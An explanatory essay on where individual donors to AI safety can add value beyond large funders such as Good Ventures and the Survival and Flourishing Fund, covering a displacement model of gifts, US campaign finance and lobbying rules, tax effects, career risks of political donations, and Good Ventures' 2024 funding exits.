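# Where individual donors can do what large AI safety funders cannot

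## Who funds AI safety, and when a private gift adds something

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. It includes technical research on testing and controlling the systems, policy work on how governments should regulate them, and training people to do either. AI companies and governments pay for part of it. Philanthropy pays for much of the rest, and most of that money comes from a handful of very rich donors who rely on professional grantmakers. Someone with $1,000 or $100,000 to give therefore has to ask whether the recipient would have got the money anyway.

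### The funders

The largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, investigates possible grants and recommends them to Good Ventures. The two are separate organisations, largely because Open Philanthropy always hoped to work for many donors, as it explained in its review of 2024. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed that year. In 2025, they supplied over $200 million of a total above $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Those figures cover every cause it works on, including global health and farm animals.

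According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. As recently as March, the chief executive had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, so any estimate of what the large funders leave undone quickly becomes outdated.

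Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, is a smaller and older source. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million of grants for 2024 across all causes. Much of this giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds. Outside evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn then decides how far to defer to each evaluator, and can adjust the final amounts. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations. About 86% of that, or close to $30 million, went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million, some of it in separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

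The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a much smaller, pooled fund, meaning that many donors paid in and a few grantmakers decided where the money went. EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism project that housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $40,000, and the total over nine years was about as much as SFF recommended in one year. The fund's managers announced in 2026 that they were closing it. EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which is starting with about $1 million and expects to keep most grants below $150,000.

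Individual donors are harder to count, since many send money straight to the recipient. Some give through funds such as Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which 2,000 people use, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Others use Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders based partly on guesses from public information, reports that Manifund moved $6 million through 234 grants in 2025. By its figures, Coefficient gave roughly 70% of the listed funders' total that year. That share hardly changes if Coefficient's own, lower total replaces the digest's estimate. The digest warns that some money is counted twice, as when one funder gives through another.

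### What each legal form may pay for

US law allows donors to do different things depending on the legal vehicle they give through. This partly explains why individuals and large funders differ in what they can do. A large funder here means a foundation or adviser that moves tens of millions of dollars a year or more through professional staff.

| Vehicle | What it may pay for | Can the donor deduct the gift from tax? |
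|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Grants to charities and, with more paperwork, other charitable work; no candidates and no earmarked lobbying | Yes |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Research, education and a limited amount of lobbying; nothing for or against a candidate | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation | Unlimited lobbying and some election activity | No |
| Super PAC | Unlimited election spending that it does not coordinate with a candidate; no gifts to candidates | No |
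| Candidate campaign | The campaign's own staff, advertising and travel, from donations that the law caps for each donor | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Grants to charities that the donor recommends; no candidates and no super PACs | Yes |

Once donors put money into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, it cannot be used for a political campaign, but they can spend their personal money on anything listed in the table. Moskovitz and Tuna can also give personally, but the cap on gifts to a candidate is the same for every donor, regardless of wealth.

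An institution may also decline to fund what the law allows. SFF will not recommend money for an individual researcher who lacks a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on the researcher's behalf. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the announcement by the fund's outgoing lead, describes similar constraints. Most of the fund's grants caused little difficulty for its host charity. But many of those the lead had been most excited about went to individuals, to companies or to work close to policy, and these took up disproportionate time and carried legal or reputational risk for the host. The fund existed to make small, unusual grants, but its host's circumstances narrowed what it would consider, so over the years the lead considered fewer grants of this kind. The lead calls this a reasonable tradeoff for the charity, and the successor fund intends to keep such grants in scope.

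### Displacement

Suppose a donor sends $10,000 to a research group that already has a grant from Good Ventures. When the grant comes up for renewal, the grantmaker sees a smaller gap in the group's budget and recommends $9,000 less. The group ends up $1,000 better off, and Good Ventures has $9,000 to spend on something else. Displacement is the share of a gift that a large funder offsets by giving less to the same recipient, in this case 90%.

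The value of the gift then has two parts, one for the dollars that stay with the recipient and one for the dollars that the large funder moves elsewhere:

V = G[(1 − d)v + d·u]

Here G is the size of the gift, d is the share displaced, v is the good the recipient does with a dollar, and u is the good a dollar does in the large funder's next-best use. Only the ratio of v to u matters for comparing gifts, so for convenience we set u to 1 and measure everything in large-funder dollars.

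With d at 0.9, a recipient somewhat better than the large funder's next-best use, at v = 1.2, yields 0.12 + 0.9 = 1.02 per dollar. An outstanding recipient, at v = 3, yields only 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Without displacement, the same two recipients yield 1.2 and 3. So a donor who finds a decent group that no large funder will fund does as much good per dollar as one who finds an outstanding group that a large funder mostly covers. This is why individual donors look for a niche, a kind of gift that they can make and large funders cannot or will not.

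The advantage of a gift over giving the same money to the large funder is its yield per dollar minus u, which equals (1 − d)(v − u). If v is below u, the advantage is negative, and low displacement makes it worse. With u = 1, a gift to a poor recipient with v = 0.5 yields 0.95 per dollar when the large funder displaces 90% of it, because most of the money goes to better recipients, but only 0.5 when the donor is the sole funder. A niche therefore matters only if the work in it is good. A lack of other willing funders is no evidence that a project deserves funding, and may be mild evidence that it doesn't.

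Displacement can also be negative. Many policy groups want less than half of their budget to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving points out in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that under such a limit, a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. In the formula, d becomes −1 and the yield becomes 2v − u, which is 1.4 for the decent recipient and 5 for the outstanding one. The yield is zero for the poor recipient because the gift draws a Good Ventures dollar away from a better use.

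SFF made about $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as outside donations come in, at rates such as $0.50, $1 or $3 for each dollar given. A pledge like this raises the value of a donor's gift only if other donors would have left part of the match unclaimed.

### How much do the large funders displace?

No one can look up d for a given charity, but one published estimate offers a clue. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. If that is right, displacement for those gifts must be well below 90%, because at d = 0.9 a recipient would need a v of 11 for a gift to reach even the low end of that range. The estimate deserves some discount because Coefficient was recruiting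 donors, the figure concerns people who give at least $250,000 a year, and it dates from October 2025, before Good Ventures' own spending jumped.

A better clue is an exchange under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post in which Coefficient's AI team warned that a lack of staff would leave millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. A commenter who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF found this baffling, and named five well-known organisations that the commenter thought could each use another $10 million well. The commenter asked why Coefficient, which had about $1 billion to give in 2026, had not simply given them the money. Coefficient replied with several reasons why a group it likes may still be short of money, and these reasons have quite different consequences for a private donor.

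Some groups are trying to diversify their funders and find it harder to raise money from other sources than from Coefficient. If a donor gives to one of these groups, other funders are unlikely to cut their own grants much in response, and the gift may attract more money. Other groups could put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Other funders won't offset a gift to these groups either, but Coefficient has in effect judged that the money would do more good elsewhere, so the donor does better by giving there only if that judgment is wrong.

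Coefficient has not yet got round to some groups, which have either found new uses for money since their last grant or are waiting for a renewal. A gift to one of them fills a real gap when it arrives. Months later, though, a grant investigator may notice the group's larger bank balance and recommend a smaller grant, so the gift may end up replacing some of Coefficient's money. Even then, the group has had money sooner, which can be worth a good deal if it would otherwise have postponed hiring. Coefficient's last explanation was that sometimes a group has just won a large grant and the news has not spread, in which case another gift adds little.

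The staff shortage also affects u. If Good Ventures already has more money than its advisers can place, a dollar freed up by a private gift will sit unspent for a time before it reaches the next-best grant. That delay lowers u relative to v, so displacement reduces the value of a gift by more than the examples with u = 1 suggest. If u fell to 0.5, for instance, the superb group that a large funder mostly covers would yield only 0.75 per dollar, while the decent group that no large funder will support would still yield 1.2.

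The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives other donors more information than most funders do. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives those donors recommendations for funding beyond the amount Tallinn chose to provide. He had already settled his amounts for that round, so a private gift should displace little of his money, at least until the next round. But Tallinn has already funded what looked best, so further dollars to the round's applicants will probably do somewhat less good than the earlier ones.

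### Kaufman's list

The debate over where independent donors have an edge predates most of this money. Jeff Kaufman (2024), in *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, set out the main candidates in November 2024. Kaufman works on early detection of pandemics at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, and was writing about donors to several causes, AI among them. The possible advantages were these:

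- Donors can make up for the areas that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, which seemed to include digital minds, wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and gene editing.
- Many individuals are better placed to back work that could embarrass Open Philanthropy or its other grantees.
- The law limits what each person may give directly to a US candidate, and such money goes further than donations to a super PAC.
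- Some advocacy groups do better when they can show broad support, or would suffer from an association with billionaires, even where no law restricts who may fund them.
- In other countries' politics, Open Philanthropy's money may be illegal or merely counter-productive, while people who give in their own country are doing what is normal.

In a footnote, Kaufman considered a sixth advantage, that donors may know of strong projects through friends and colleagues. Personal knowledge matters a great deal in judging an early project, but Kaufman tentatively thought that turning so many friendships into possible funding relationships does more harm than good.

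Coefficient has since conceded a fair part of this. In its October 2025 appeal, it says that some conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for Good Ventures, and that a group working on European policy benefits from identifiably European funders. It adds that other funders can correct its mistakes, an advantage not among Kaufman's five. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see how advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research, and is glad that the smaller, independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work.

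All five of Kaufman's points are reasons to expect a low d, but none establishes v, which takes work to find out. Kaufman admitted that the family had mostly given to funds and made little use of its independence, because comparing opportunities is laborious and both adults had full-time jobs they thought important. The post was really a request for someone to advise people who give perhaps $20,000 to $100,000 a year. One person who replied, a former EA Funds grantmaker with several years in AI governance, knew of a set of organisations that Open Philanthropy's own grantmakers thought good but that other donors were better suited to fund. The names were available by private message.

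## What individuals can give to politics and large funders cannot

After years of preferring funds, Kaufman now thinks one item on that list, gifts to political candidates, should be his main form of giving (*Coming Around To Political Donations*, 2026). Foundations can't give to candidates, and the very rich face the same cap as he does. Much of what employees of the AI company Anthropic will probably give away sits in donor-advised funds, which can't give to candidates either. So an ordinary person's after-tax income is unusually well suited to these gifts.

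Eric Neyman, who set up a working group to find and rank political donations, had made a related case eight months earlier in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025). He asked readers to support Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress. He thought that billionaires had already paid for much of the best technical safety research, whereas a member of Congress who put AI safety first might be the only one. He thought such a member could steer some federal money towards AI safety, improve other members' AI bills and sponsor a major bill if the politics became more favourable. Whether a donation achieves any of this depends on the candidate and the race.

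### Who can give, and how much

In the 2025–2026 cycle, an individual could give a candidate for federal office up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign finance law. Primaries and general elections count separately, so one person could give one candidate $7,000 over the cycle, which ended on November 3, 2026, according to *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), a note by the law firm Covington. The FEC adjusts the limits for inflation in odd-numbered years, so the next limits will probably be a little higher.

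A campaign that wants $1 million in hard money, meaning donations made directly to it, needs at least 143 people to give the full $7,000 each. Moskovitz and Tuna could be two of them, and could also each give $7,000 to every other candidate they liked, because the Supreme Court struck down the limit on one person's total giving in 2014 (OPB, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*, 2026). A billionaire can therefore support far more candidates than a well-paid engineer, but each campaign still needs many willing donors.

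Donors cannot easily get round this limit. According to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute*, someone who has reached it may not give a friend money to pass on to the same candidate. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) can collect up to $5,000 a year from each donor, but it can give only $3,500 per election to any one candidate, or $5,000 if it qualifies as a multicandidate committee. A thousand people who pool their money this way can therefore give a candidate little more than one person could alone. Donors can still share the work of choosing candidates. Kaufman drew on advice from Neyman's group and from the Secure AI Project, an advocacy organisation, and then gave in his own name.

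US citizens and permanent residents may give to candidates, but foreign nationals without permanent residency, federal contractors and corporations may not. The ban on corporations covers incorporated charities, so a charity could not give to a candidate even if tax law allowed it. Teenagers may give if the decision and the money are really their own.

A donor can give the full $7,000 before the primary. If the candidate loses the primary, the campaign has to return the half meant for the general election. Neyman recommends giving the full amount even to a candidate who will probably lose, because the larger total makes the campaign look stronger in the meantime and the donor is likely to get half of it back. The refund may take a while. In the comments, Neyman recalled one campaign that got in touch about a refund roughly nine months after its candidate lost.

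### Hard money and outside spending

A large donor who has reached the cap can still give any amount to a super PAC, but campaigns would much rather have the money themselves.

Part of the reason is that a campaign controls how its hard money is spent. It can hire staff, hold rallies or advertise whatever message it thinks is working. A super PAC mostly buys advertising, and has to guess what would help because it can't coordinate with the campaign. In Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026), the political strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, warns that an outside group's mistakes can hurt the candidate it supports. He says candidates typically want a fully funded campaign first and friendly outside spending second.

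Hard money also buys more advertising per dollar. Broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at the lowest rate they offer any commercial advertiser for a comparable slot, while super PACs pay much more, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

Politicians and unions also treat early fundraising as evidence that a candidate can win, and they don't like to waste an endorsement on someone who can't. A large first fundraising total may even keep rivals out of the race. Neyman thinks this signaling accounts for half or more of the value of an early donation, and that outside spending can't do much of it.

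He guesses that a super PAC's dollar does about a quarter as much as an early hard dollar. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), an anonymous post, puts outside support at less than a fifth as effective, except where a campaign is silly or an outside group is very clever. These are rules of thumb from people who favour such donations, and I would not rely on the exact ratio.

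The amounts so far are modest. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 campaign donations totaling more than $880,000, by Transformer's count of FEC filings. The average donor gave about $12,500 in total, which implies roughly 70 donors. The median donation was $3,500, the cap for one election. By then, AI-related super PACs on all sides had directed $25 million towards races. If Neyman's ratio is right, the employees' money was worth about $3.5 million of outside spending, or a seventh of the super PACs' total. That is too little to offset the super PACs everywhere, but it could matter in the few races where the employees concentrated it.

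On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court gave large donors a better way to support candidates. In *NRSC v. FEC*, it struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates. For a House candidate in most states, the 2026 limit had been $65,300. An individual can give up to $44,300 a year to each of a party's three national committees, or $132,900 in all, and the committees can now spend as much as they like in coordination with candidates. They may also get the cheap advertising rates that candidates get. The broadcasting regulator has issued guidance that they can, although the government's lawyers took the opposite view in the case. The law firm Covington expects parties to gain influence and super PACs to matter relatively less.

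The ruling narrows the small donor's advantage mostly in general elections, because coordinated party spending supports a party's nominees and does little for a newcomer in a primary. In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. The party also chooses which candidates to help, and it has no reason to favour those who care about AI safety. Donors can't get around the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving through the party, because a gift earmarked for one candidate still counts towards the cap for that candidate (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026).

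### Lobbying

The individual's advantage is much weaker in lobbying, where the law restricts foundations and charities but sets no cap for each donor.

Private foundations face the tightest rules. Under section 4945 of the tax code, a foundation that spends money on lobbying or a political campaign owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes another 5%, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 4945 Taxes on taxable expenditures*. If the foundation doesn't correct the payment in time, it owes a further 100%, according to PolicyRisk's *§4945 Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*. There are exceptions for nonpartisan research and for unearmarked grants to charities that lobby.

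Public charities may lobby up to a limit. For those that choose to have the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measure their lobbying by spending, the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a sliding scale. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its work, plus smaller percentages of spending above that. A charity that spends $2 million a year may spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, and one that spends $10 million may spend $650,000. The limit never exceeds $1 million, however large the charity. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over four years.

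For a 501(c)(4), lobbying can be the sole activity, according to the IRS, while election work may not be its primary activity.

A donor who wants to pay for unrestricted lobbying therefore gives to a 501(c)(4), and a rich donor can do that as easily as anyone else. Coefficient Giving has a sister organisation for this, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which kept the old name. According to Legis1, which tracks lobbying filings, the fund filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000 of work by the same lobbying firm. Neither report specified an issue, so the lobbying may not have been about AI.

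Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its charity and its advocacy arm, according to a forum thread, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A $5,000 gift to a group like these adds little that a large donor could not supply. An individual has a better chance of filling a gap at a smaller organisation that large donors have missed, or at one that needs many donors.

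### What a political gift costs after tax

Political donations are relatively expensive because, unlike charitable gifts, they aren't tax-deductible. Someone who pays tax at 35% and gives a charity $5,385 gets $1,885 back, so the gift costs $3,500. A campaign donation that costs the same is only $3,500, so it has to do about 1.54 times as much good per dollar to be the better use of the money. The difference mostly disappears for donors who don't itemise deductions.

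The gap is wider for people whose wealth is in shares that have risen in value, as is common among employees of AI companies. They owe capital gains tax if they sell shares to fund a campaign donation. According to a correction to the Transformer article, they don't owe it if they give the shares themselves to a charity or a 501(c)(4). Donors to a charity can generally also deduct the shares' full market value.

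The table shows how much each recipient gets from a gift that leaves the donor $3,500 worse off. It assumes income tax of 35%, capital gains tax of 20%, and shares that the donor got for almost nothing and has held for more than a year.

| Recipient | Gift from salary | Gift funded by shares |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate campaign | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation | $3,500 | $4,375 |
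| Public charity or donor-advised fund | $5,385 | $7,778 |

With shares, a dollar given to the campaign has to do 2.2 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. Some shares are less attractive to give to a private foundation, because donors can generally deduct only what they paid for them. Most publicly traded stock is exempt from this limit. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test* (2025) lists the limit among the disadvantages of foundation status.

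These incentives help explain the shortage Kaufman describes. They encourage people with a lot of stock to move it into donor-advised funds, so donors who expect to support candidates need to keep some money outside them.

### When the number of donors matters

Some recipients care who their money comes from. Public First's support for Bores led his opponents to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires, according to Transformer, and backing from Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, has also become awkward for some candidates. That accusation is less convincing against a campaign or advocacy group with a thousand small donors. According to the thread on 501(c)(4) groups, the Secure AI Project was especially keen to attract individual donors, at any amount, because they would show a broader base of support. In a comment on Neyman's post, Marcus Abramovitch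 hoped that donations would reveal a political coalition for AI safety somewhat like the one for the environment.

The benefits and risks of donating may be different for donors outside the US, whose advantage in their own countries' politics was also on Kaufman's list. One commenter on *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, apparently writing about Australia, thought a donation there could have a significantly higher expected value, though much less so if it went to a major party or a well-funded minor one. The commenter added that senior policy jobs there are less political, so a donation is less likely to hurt a career. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that American advice may not apply elsewhere.

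US charities also have a legal reason to want many donors. Most must pass a "public support test" to avoid becoming private foundations. The usual version requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the public. According to Public Counsel, a legal aid organisation, gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, while government grants and grants from other publicly supported charities generally count in full.

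Suppose that over five years a charity receives $4 million from one foundation and $1 million from 500 people who give $2,000 each. Its total support is $5 million, and 2% of that is $100,000. Only $100,000 of the foundation's $4 million counts, while all the small gifts do:

($100,000 + $1,000,000) / $5,000,000 = 22%

The charity falls well short of a third and would need about $825,000 more to get there with small gifts alone. Small donors would then supply a little over 31% of its money, so each dollar they gave would allow the foundation to give about $2.19. If the foundation is willing to give more and only the test stops it, displacement is strongly negative, as it is for the policy groups that limit their reliance on one source.

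In practice the test is easier to pass. New charities pass automatically for their first five years. A charity with between 10% and a third public support can still qualify if it can show from the facts and circumstances that it normally gets a substantial part of its support from the public. Raising money continuously and having a board that represents broad public interests both help. Our 22% charity might well pass that way. But one rich individual can't replace many donors, because the 2% limit applies to a $500,000 gift from a person just as it does to one from a foundation.

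A policy group that is a public charity has good reason not to come close to being classified as a private foundation. As a private foundation, it would owe tax on its investment income, have to distribute a minimum amount each year, and lose the lobbying allowance that public charities have.

### Career and privacy costs

Anyone can look up donations to a campaign. Federal campaigns must report the name, address, occupation and employer of each person who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, according to the legal notice on a WinRed donation page. Donors to charities and 501(c)(4) groups can generally stay private, which is one reason to prefer those groups despite their weaker effect on elections.

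The main worry is that a donation to one party will rule the donor out of a government job under the other. The anonymous post on career costs, whose author consulted about seven people in policy, distinguishes between political appointments and civil service jobs. The White House personnel office screens the roughly 4,000 political appointees for loyalty. The author had heard of someone who missed out on a fairly important job because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years before. It is illegal to consider donations when filling the roughly 2.4 million civil service jobs, but the author suspects that the Trump administration sometimes does so. The author estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20% harder to become a civil servant. Donations seem to matter little for technical jobs without leadership duties.

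Neyman estimated the risk. He gave a 50% chance that a present or future administration would discriminate by donation history and, if it did, a 20% chance that a donation would keep a technical researcher from getting a government job, for a combined chance of 10%. He doubled that for governance researchers. But he thought only 5–10% of typical technical researchers would ever seek such a job, so the chance that a donation would keep one of them from a government career is between 0.5% and 1%. He concluded that most technical researchers should donate, and that for governance researchers it was a close call. He also estimated a 1–2% chance that a donation to Democrats would prevent a permanent resident from becoming a citizen, a risk that some people will reasonably find too high.

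Small gifts are the worst choice, because they can do much of the career damage of a large one and almost none of the good. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* relays reports that people accidentally ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs with gifts of less than $10. Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared the post on career damage on another forum, advises anyone considering giving Democrats less than $1,000 to give either nothing or more than $1,000. By the same logic, someone who already has a record of donations has less to lose from the next one. Giving to both parties doesn't restore neutrality, according to the post.

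Abramovitch, commenting on Neyman's post, thought these fears were badly exaggerated. He argued that nobody looks up other people's donations, that concern about AI is an easy reason to defend, and that politicians forgive far worse. JD Vance once called Trump an idiot and later became his vice president. Another commenter, Dicentra, replied that the claim about nobody looking up donations was false, and irresponsible to make to anyone seriously considering government work. People inside the government had told Dicentra that the administration was checking whether applicants had supported Democrats. Abramovitch then backed off that claim by "maybe 20%", but maintained that people overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially within three years.

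Dicentra makes the stronger case about whether anyone looks, although the evidence is all second-hand. Abramovitch's point about the odds still holds, and it fits Neyman's figures. The post on career costs reaches a similar division of labour. It includes a quiz that awards points for things like a security clearance, seniority and willingness to work for Trump, and subtracts them for past donations to Democrats. Under its guidance, people who score 11 or more should not give to Democrats, but most technical people will score less. Those actively considering a policy career should mostly not give at all, unless they would give at least $10,000 over two years and are content to give only to Republicans. This leaves campaigns short of some of their best-informed potential donors, since the people who follow AI policy most closely often have the most to lose by giving.

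## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024, and who stepped in

Campaign finance law stops foundations from donating to candidates, but the first item on Kaufman's list exists because a funder chose to withdraw. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. The exits didn't close any whole programme and made up less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, Good Ventures would also stop adding new causes in the near term.

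The foundation said it had expanded quickly over the previous couple of years while working towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, which would eventually use up its money. It hadn't planned adequately for the significant time and energy each new cause took from its leaders. It now wanted a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in more strongly. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It acknowledged that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded, and hoped other donors would take up some of them.

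Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, shared the news on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He said Good Ventures would not fund, for example, research on whether digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious, could matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring this as a new focus area. Berger also warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so he expected the opportunities left for other funders to look stronger than before.

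Because of that higher bar, 5% is a poor guide to how much changed. The figure describes the areas Good Ventures was leaving, and reflects little of an area staff had hoped to enter or the grants they would no longer recommend in the areas that stayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, was confident that Open Philanthropy's staff saw a huge shift, and offered to bet on the results of a staff survey. Berger thought staff would disagree about how damaging the new constraints were.

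### Subjects and organisations

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas Good Ventures had stopped funding. In the thread under Open Philanthropy's post, a small donor asked for one, because donors and founders needed to know which areas might now be short of money. Moskovitz declined to give details, saying that critics treated each new piece of information as something else to attack. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. The lack of detail made it harder for other donors to step in, as both organisations hoped they would.

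Commenters pieced together a partial list, similar to the one Kaufman gave later that year. The cuts to work on wild animals and invertebrates did not change the total budget for farm animals.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. According to an admittedly speculative estimate made a few months later, it had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience. Other donors had replaced some of that money but made no long-term commitments.

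Good Ventures also made two less visible exits that matter for AI, from AI policy work by groups on the American right and from macrostrategy. Macrostrategy is research on the largest questions about humanity's long-run future, such as how the arrival of advanced AI might go and what to do first. Berger's October 2025 update is the clearest sign that Good Ventures had been holding back on both, because it announced that the foundation would now consider a wider range of grants in these areas.

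Habryka had complained before then that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund anything associated with the right in US politics. Others pointed to its 2021 support for a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference. That grant came three years before the exits and had nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't answer his complaint about what came later.

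People in the debate also confused two kinds of loss. When a large funder leaves a subject such as digital minds, every group working on it is short of money, including the best one. When the funder stays in the subject but declines a particular organisation, it will probably pay someone else to do similar work. A donor who funds the rejected organisation therefore needs some reason to think it is better than the ones the large funder still supports.

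Lightcone seems to belong mostly to the second case. Besides LessWrong, it runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and helps maintain the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving still funds this general type of project. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, its open call for work that builds the field's capacity covers online infrastructure, coworking and event spaces, and grants average around $300,000. But the grantmaker who used to evaluate Lightcone described the exit as covering a "broad space", so the exclusion may cover more than one organisation but not the whole subject.

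### Moskovitz's reasons

Habryka first guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He suspected that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the work and that Open Philanthropy lacked the time to persuade them. He also guessed that they worried about damage to their public reputation, or about work that was "weird" in ways that might cause other problems.

Moskovitz called the second guess basically right, then withdrew the comment when readers took the guess to be only about reputation. He had thought its mention of other costs made it broader than that. "'PR risk' is an unnecessarily narrow mental frame for why we're focusing," he wrote. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as "more finite than capital". He later asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him.

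Moskovitz gave two examples of how his belief in a cause affected what he was willing to bear for it. His national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it enough to carry on. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced, and worried that the money and attention might do more good for chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing. He would much rather see "someone who actually feels strongly about that take the wheel".

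He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money, and wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants." He objected to finding out that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

Delegating the decisions didn't relieve Moskovitz of this responsibility. A commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent regranter, which could then support unusual projects without asking the foundation. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that the choices weren't his. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Good Ventures had made a grant in 2019 to a group that later backed Boudin, but the grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin. A public statement explaining this had helped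 only a little.

He also could not easily cut only the grants that would cause trouble. He first tried what he called a scalpel, but his impressions of a grant when it was made did not reliably predict how he would feel about the results. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. So he made broad cuts and accepted that some good projects would lose funding.

He worried that the subject of digital minds would encourage people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. But he did not oppose the research. He counted digital minds as "within the circle of moral concern", thought the field needed little money at that stage, and hoped for a funder who would also take part in its intellectual and public debates. More generally, he wrote, "I'm explicitly pro-funding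 by others."

A commenter doubted that new funders would help much, since they might care less than Good Ventures did about embarrassing everyone else. Moskovitz thought that spreading grants across funders sometimes reduced some risks, and that it also divided the work of explaining and defending the grants.

His account implies that small donors have an advantage even if he made no mistake. If each area takes a roughly fixed amount of the founders' attention, however little money it needs, they have reason to drop the smallest areas first, even where each dollar does a lot of good. Someone who gives $5,000 to research on digital minds will rarely have to defend the whole field to journalists or settle disputes about what belongs in it.

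The reason for an exit also affects how strongly it counts as evidence against the work. Moskovitz's doubts about insect welfare were partly about the work's merit, so they are some evidence against it. The exit from digital minds is much weaker evidence, because he wanted others to fund the research and Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in funding it themselves.

### Habryka's account

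Habryka thought Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might reach while pursuing the same aims as the foundation, rather than concentrating on fewer subjects. He based this on an email he had received, what he had heard from others and the case of his own organisation, Lightcone. Lightcone worked on AI safety, Good Ventures' highest priority among the subjects in dispute, yet Open Philanthropy apparently could not recommend a grant to it.

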